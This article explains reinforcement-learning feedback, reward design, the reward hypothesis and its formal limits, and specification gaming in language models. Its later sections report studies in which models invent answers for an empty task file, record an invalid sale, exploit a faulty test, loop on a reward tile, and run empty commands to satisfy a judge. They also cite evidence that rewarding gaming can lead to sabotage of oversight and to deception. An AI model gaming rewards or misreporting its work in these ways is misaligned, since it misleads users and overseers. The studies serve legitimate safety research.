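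Comparisons fit the scheme less well. Evaluative feedback, as Littman defined it, doesn't show whether another action would have been better, whereas a comparison does so for one alternative. A comparison still gives less information than supervised feedback, because both answers may be bad. In the restaurant example, the manager would remark that the bar would have been better than the large table, without saying whether a third option was better still. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) accordingly lists preferences and evaluative feedback as separate kinds of guidance. RLHF uses supervised feedback when people write answers, then comparisons when they rank answers, and then evaluative feedback when the reward model scores a new answer.

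The scheme also leaves out what the learner knows at the start. A program that chose words at random would almost never produce a sensible answer, so it could learn nothing from scores. Pretraining on text solves this problem before reinforcement learning begins, much as AlphaGo's designers first trained it on human games. Pretraining also changes the role of exploration. The website in the review favoured layouts it had rarely shown, whereas the penalty in RLHF discourages answers that the starting model would rarely give.

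### Checked answers and long tasks

A reward model only estimates what people would say. In mathematics and programming, a proof checker or a test suite can provide a verifiable reward instead. Littman said in the 2026 interview that such checks give a system real feedback. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) traces the large-scale use of this method to OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

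A common algorithm for this kind of training, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same problem many times. Say 8 of 32 attempts pass the check and score 1, while 24 fail and score −1. GRPO subtracts the average, −0.5, from each score and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.87, so each success counts as about +1.7 and each failure as about −0.6. These values estimate the advantage, the same quantity that MacGlashan and colleagues saw in people's praise. A language model can start from the same prompt as often as its trainers like, whereas a restaurant host can't replay an evening. But if all 32 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

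Feedback is sequential again when the model works as an agent. To fix a bug, an agent may read files, run commands, edit code and run tests over dozens of steps, and each step changes what it sees next. If the only score comes from the final tests, GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same credit, so a useless command in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the edit that fixed the bug. Littman warned about this mistake with the example of a noughts and crosses player who blames all the moves of a lost game equally.

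One remedy is to have another language model judge the agent's progress along the way. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) ask a model to rate an attempt on a 20-level scale, then average the levels, weighted by the probability the model gives each, instead of taking only the likeliest. With these ratings as a frequent reward, a robot learner reached the same performance with about 1.8 times less experience than when it was rewarded only for final success. In mathematics the gain was only about 1.1 times. In tests on computer tasks, the judge scored the successful attempt above the failed one in only about 78% of pairs.

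Wang and colleagues have their agent first write a plan for the task, divided into stages such as finding the cause, repairing it and testing the repair. Each stage has conditions that the agent should have met by the end. Programs check these conditions where they can, and a language model judges the rest. A step in a successful attempt scores 1.5 if its stage met the conditions and 0.5 if not. In a failed attempt, the scores are −0.8 and −1.2, so the final outcome still matters most. Steps that match a list of useless patterns, such as repeating the same command, score −1 or less whatever the outcome. The algorithm compares each step with steps from the same stage of other attempts. It uses the stage scores only when no attempt at a problem succeeded or at least three quarters did, since the final outcome alone is least informative in those cases.

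A model with 9 billion parameters trained this way solved 64.2% of the problems in SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software bugs, up from 44.0% before. Any reinforcement learning would have produced some of that gain, so a shorter side-by-side test is more informative. Trained only on final outcomes, the same starting model improved for about 15 training steps but fell back to roughly its initial level by step 20. With the stage and step scores, it improved throughout and reached 56.0% after 30 steps. A model with 27 billion parameters, which already solved 83.0%, gained only 1.2 percentage points from the full training, but 7.7 on a test of general computer tasks.

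One of those tasks shows where the extra information comes from. The 27-billion-parameter model failed it before training and again after 40 and 80 training steps, but the share of stages that met their conditions rose across those attempts from 2 of 8 to 4 of 7 and then 5 of 6. After 120 steps, the model solved the task.

The stage scores work only with the penalties for useless steps. When Wang and colleagues removed the penalties and repeated the 30-step training, the result fell from 56.0% to 49.4%. The agent had learned to run empty or repeated commands to satisfy the language model that judged its stages, which is a case of specification gaming.

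## Whether a reward function can say what people want

An agent that runs empty commands to satisfy its judge is doing what its training rewarded, so the mistake is in the reward function. Littman's 2015 review compared the reward function to a program and the learning algorithm to the interpreter that turns it into behaviour. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) added the environment as the program's input and the learned policy as its output. A good program works on every valid input, so a good reward function should produce the right behaviour in any restaurant, not only in the one its author had in mind. Littman complained in the review that researchers had kept improving the interpreters but had given little attention to programming them.

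A designer does not have to write the whole program by hand, and the review listed some other routes. One is to change a reward function in ways that preserve the best behaviour, which researchers call reward shaping. A dog that gets a treat only at the door learns slowly, but extra treats along the path can make it walk in circles, as in the experiment by Ho and colleagues. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this to the reward for a move from s to s′:

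γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose there is no discounting, and the potential is 0 at the start of the path, 1 in the middle and 2 at the door. Each step forward adds 1 to the reward and each step back subtracts 1, so walking in a circle adds nothing overall. With discounting, the extra rewards over an endless run add up to minus the potential of the first state, whatever the route, so the best policy stays the best.

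Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain an expert's behaviour. A program that observes a host keeping the large table free might infer that large parties are valuable. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including every shaped version of the right one and even a function that is 0 everywhere, since it makes all policies equally good. The third route, evolutionary search, tries many reward functions and keeps those whose learners do best on some outer measure of success, which somebody still has to choose. Littman had simulated this with David Ackley in the early 1990s.

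Littman also wanted reward functions to have the abstraction (leaving out detail), modularity (building from separate parts) and encapsulation (keeping the workings of one part from affecting another) that make large programs manageable. Plain numbers offer little of this. A designer who adds a penalty for scuffing a wall has to decide how it compares with the penalty for dropping a fork and with every other number already in the function.

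### The reward hypothesis

Improving a reward function helps only if reward functions can express what the designer wants. The reward hypothesis is that they always can, because any goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number received over time. Researchers usually credit the hypothesis to Richard Sutton, who stated it in 2004, and sometimes also to Littman, who lectured on it in 2017. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) also cites the 2015 review for it, although the review does not state it in those words.

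Littman helped to test the hypothesis as a co-author of *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). The team studied Markov reward functions, in which the reward depends on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier. They considered three ways to define a task, as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. Either ranking may leave some pairs unranked. For each definition, they proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function.

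An example with two states and two actions shows why. A robot alternates between a left room and a right room, whatever it does, and presses a red or a blue button in each. It has four policies, named with the left room first: red-red, red-blue, blue-red and blue-blue. Every policy except blue-blue is acceptable, and the acceptable ones should all be optimal. Red-red and blue-red differ only in the left room, so if both are optimal, the two buttons must be equally good there. Red-red and red-blue differ only in the right room, so the buttons must be equally good there too. Since the choice of button then makes no difference in either room, blue-blue is also optimal.

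A designer can get round this by letting the acceptable policies differ in value. With a reward of 1 for red and 0 for blue, all three acceptable policies have a higher value than blue-blue. Letting the values differ does not help if the task is to press a different button in each room. Whatever the rewards, the values of red-blue and blue-red add up to the same total as those of red-red and blue-blue, because each pair of policies uses each button once in each room. The two acceptable policies therefore cannot both be better than the two unacceptable ones.

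A more natural example is a robot on a grid that may walk in any direction as long as it never turns. If the state includes only the robot's position, no reward can depend on which way it was walking before. Adding the direction to the state solves the problem. So the theorem limits what rewards can express with a given description of the state, and a designer who can enlarge that description can often avoid the limit.

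Abel and colleagues also gave algorithms that either find a suitable reward function or show that none exists. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each weight depends on how often and how soon the policy takes a given action in a given state. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm looks for rewards that give them all the same value, and a higher one than any unacceptable policy that differs from one of them in a single action. It only has to check these neighbours, because improving a bad policy one action at a time leads through one of them before reaching the best policy. The conditions are all linear, so a computer can solve them efficiently.

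The algorithms need a complete description of the environment, which a designer rarely has. Some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of several environments, but no single function that works in all of them. Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward function. But people do not choose their goals at random, so this does not show how often a designer would meet the problem.

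### The exact conditions

Two of that team, David Abel and Will Dabney, then worked with Michael Bowling and John Martin to find out exactly when the hypothesis holds. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between gambles that lead to different histories. A Markov reward function can represent those preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

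1. Completeness: of any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: a preference between A and B stays the same if both become part of a larger gamble with the same chance of C.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference between their values by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

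The first four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They guarantee that each whole history has a value u, and that the better gamble is the one with the higher expected value. The fifth makes it possible to split that value into rewards for single steps:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t is the first step and h is the rest of the history. The formula resembles the Bellman equation, except that the discount factor can vary from step to step.

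The task of pressing different buttons in the two rooms breaks the fifth condition. Pressing red in the left room makes blue the better choice in the right room, and pressing blue first makes red better. The condition allows a first step to weaken a preference between what follows, but here the first step determines which option is preferred.

This result leaves the hypothesis open, because its truth depends on whether people's goals meet the conditions, and there are good reasons to doubt that they always do. Abel and colleagues question completeness in *Three Dogmas*, since a person may be unable to compare happiness with justice, which is different from finding them equally good. Attitudes to risk are another difficulty. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) give the example of someone who prefers a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble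 is worth 5.5 on average, so a learner that maximizes expected reward takes it.

Skalse and Abate also proved that a single reward function can replace several objectives only if the goal is a weighted sum of them. "Earn as much as possible, provided that safety stays above this level" is not a weighted sum, so apart from trivial cases no single reward function can express it. A reward function also typically can't express "always be able to return to the start", which concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does.

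These proofs require the reward function to rank every policy correctly. If only the best policy matters, and it takes one fixed action in each state, a suitable reward function always exists. It gives 1 for that action and 0 for any other. But a designer who can write that function already knows the right action in every state and could have given supervised feedback instead. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the ranking of the other policies affects what people get.

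### Other languages for tasks

Littman and colleagues had encountered a practical version of the problem in 2017. In their example, a robot should reach a goal without hitting anything. One route always touches a wall once on the way. On the other, the robot reaches the goal without hitting anything with probability 0.7, but with probability 0.3 it gets stuck against an obstacle forever. The robot should take the second route to have the best chance of avoiding a collision, because the first always involves one.

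Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, each step in contact with something carries a penalty of r, and the discount factor is 0.8. If discounting starts after the first step, the first route is worth 0.8 − r. The penalty for being stuck is r + 0.8r + 0.64r and so on, or 5r in total, so the second route is worth 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 5r, or 0.56 − 1.5r. The first route is therefore better for any penalty, and a larger penalty increases its lead. The designer could reverse the order only by rewarding the robot for hitting things. If the risk of getting stuck were 10%, any penalty above 0.16 would make the second route better, so a reward function that succeeds in one building can fail in another where the risk is higher.

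Littman and colleagues proposed writing the task in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The formula for this task is "no collision until the goal", and the learner maximizes the probability that it is true. The first collision makes the formula false, and later ones change nothing. A procedure translates the formula into rewards and extra states, much as a compiler translates a convenient language into one that the machine can run. The extra states record what has happened so far, in this case whether the robot has hit anything, and the rewards depend on them. Formulas can also be combined, as in "eventually pick up the passenger, and after that eventually deliver the passenger", which provides some of the modularity the review had called for.

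Ordinary temporal logic, however, is too strict for a learner. Suppose the task is to stay in a good state forever. An action that keeps the agent there with probability 1 succeeds, while one that does so with probability 0.999 per step is certain to fail eventually. No fixed number of trials can reliably tell such actions apart. Littman and colleagues therefore gave each requirement a small chance of expiring at every step. If that chance is 10%, the second action succeeds about 99% of the time, so a learner that confuses the two loses very little.

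The extra states are the price. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, another paper with Littman, point out that they can multiply until planning and learning become intractable. Their alternative goes back to plain rewards but restricts the numbers. The designer sorts states into obstacles, goals and background, and an episode ends at an obstacle or a goal. One policy is clearly better than another if, by every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, with a real advantage somewhere. Zhou and colleagues proved that no policy is clearly better than the learner's best one if the rewards obey this rule:

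obstacle reward < background reward/(1 − γ) < goal reward

The middle term is the total reward for wandering through background states forever. With γ at 0.9, it is ten times the background reward. Rewards of −1 for lava, −0.9 for each background step and 0 for the goal rank the states correctly, but wandering forever totals −9, which is worse than the −1 for jumping into the lava. Such mistakes are easy to make. Out of 1,000 random reward functions for a standard small grid, all with lava below background and background below the goal, 90.5% led to a policy that another policy clearly beat.

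The rule works without any knowledge of the environment's probabilities, which is close to writing the program once for all inputs. It can do this because it leaves difficult trade-offs unresolved. If one policy has a 5 percentage point higher chance of reaching the goal than another, but an 8 point higher chance of hitting an obstacle, neither is clearly better, and the guarantee doesn't determine which one the learner will adopt. People who deploy a robot usually care a great deal about that choice.

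### Specification gaming in language models

The theorems are about what an ideal designer could write. In practice, designers also write the wrong function. The result is specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the stated measure without doing what its designer meant.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a language model can game its task. In one, the model has to complete several short tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty, and the grading program checks only the format of the answers. The model games the task if it invents an answer without reporting that the file is empty. In another, the model can reach a sales quota only by recording an invalid sale. Two settings use programming problems in which one test expects a wrong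 result, so a correct program fails.

All the leading models in the study gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. Companies have since replaced these models, so a comparison within pairs of models is more useful. In four pairs of open models, one model had extra reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and the other did not. In every pair, the model with the extra training gamed more, at a rate 32% to 170% higher than the other model's. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others.

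Part of the increase reflects ability, since some of the untrained models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. But cheating also rose greatly in programming, which the training covered, so the models probably learned to cheat during training. Telling models not to use a particular trick reduced cheating in all but one of those tested, but a designer has to foresee the trick to forbid it.

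Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, measured the gap between the reward an agent earns and what its designer wanted. They adapted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017 in which the agent sees its reward and a hidden score measures how well it does what the designer wanted. In the boat race, the agent is meant to complete laps and earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, but it can also earn reward by stepping on and off the same tile. Çağatan and Zhao gave language models the grid as text and a list of possible actions, but did not tell them the goal. GPT-5-mini went back and forth and got a hidden score of 12.7, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and got 48.4.

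A model can fail a task because it wasn't told what the task was, so these scores are weak evidence of gaming. When the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0.

Their training experiments are more convincing. They used GRPO to train models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. Before training, the models did badly on both measures. Afterwards, the two largest did nothing but step back and forth in the boat race, which earned them a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score of about 0. In another puzzle, the agent loses visible reward for taking a forbidden shortcut only when a supervisor is present. There, visible reward ended about 15 points above the hidden score in the 14-billion-parameter run and in two of the three 7-billion runs. Finer credit assignment, prompts that encouraged exploration,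 a longer record of past steps and a bonus for randomness all failed to solve the problem.

Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, saying that the models find an easy reward at once and never try anything else. Their figures for the boat race suggest a simpler explanation. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a visible reward of only about 24 for its laps, hardly more than the 22 for stepping back and forth, so a model that discovered laps would have had little reason to prefer them. In Littman's terms, the bug was in the program, not the interpreter. A Markov reward function could fix it by taking the points back whenever the boat reverses off an arrow tile. The expressivity theorem therefore doesn't explain this failure, because rewards can express the task and this reward function was just badly written.

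### An engineering matter or a safety problem

The review treats a wrong reward function as an engineering matter and does not discuss the harm it might do. In January 2015, the month he submitted the review, Littman wrote in *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future* that the enslavement or destruction of humanity by superintelligent machines was "purely science fiction". He was responding to press coverage of a Future of Life Institute open letter that called for research on making AI robust and beneficial.

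Littman argued against the intelligence explosion, the idea that a machine as capable as a person would rapidly improve itself far beyond human level. He argued that faster computers need factories and materials as well as ingenuity, that production costs rise exponentially, and that quantum physics limits the speed of a transistor. He added that most computational problems associated with human intelligence are NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that always solves them. One of his examples, factoring large numbers, is not known to be NP-complete. People manage, he argued, by using simplified models of the world, which are less accurate, and no computer could simulate reality both accurately and faster than it happens.

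These arguments concern how capable machines can become and how quickly. They do not show that machines are limited to human ability, because a machine can use simplified models too, and perhaps better ones. They also do not settle whether a capable machine would pursue the goal its designers intended.

The case for treating badly specified goals as a safety problem starts from that last question and doesn't assume that an AI suddenly awakens. As a system gets better at raising its score, it also gets better at finding unforeseen ways to do so, and these do more damage the more the system controls. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding a model for gaming its score can make it more likely to sabotage code and oversight, and to deceive people in other situations. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue that building general AI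 around a single reward carries unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour. They recommend separate rewards for separate objectives, which would let a designer put safety strictly before performance. A single number cannot represent that ordering.

Littman said that worries such as trading programs crashing the economy or power grids overreacting and shutting down should play a central part in how people develop AI. But he regretted that the press had seized on the letter's phrase "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" as an admission that researchers might lose control. Two years later, he and his colleagues wrote that it was very difficult to specify tasks reliably with reward functions. An invented answer or a false sale is a small harm compared with the ones in the headlines, but in both cases an AI system did not do what people wanted.
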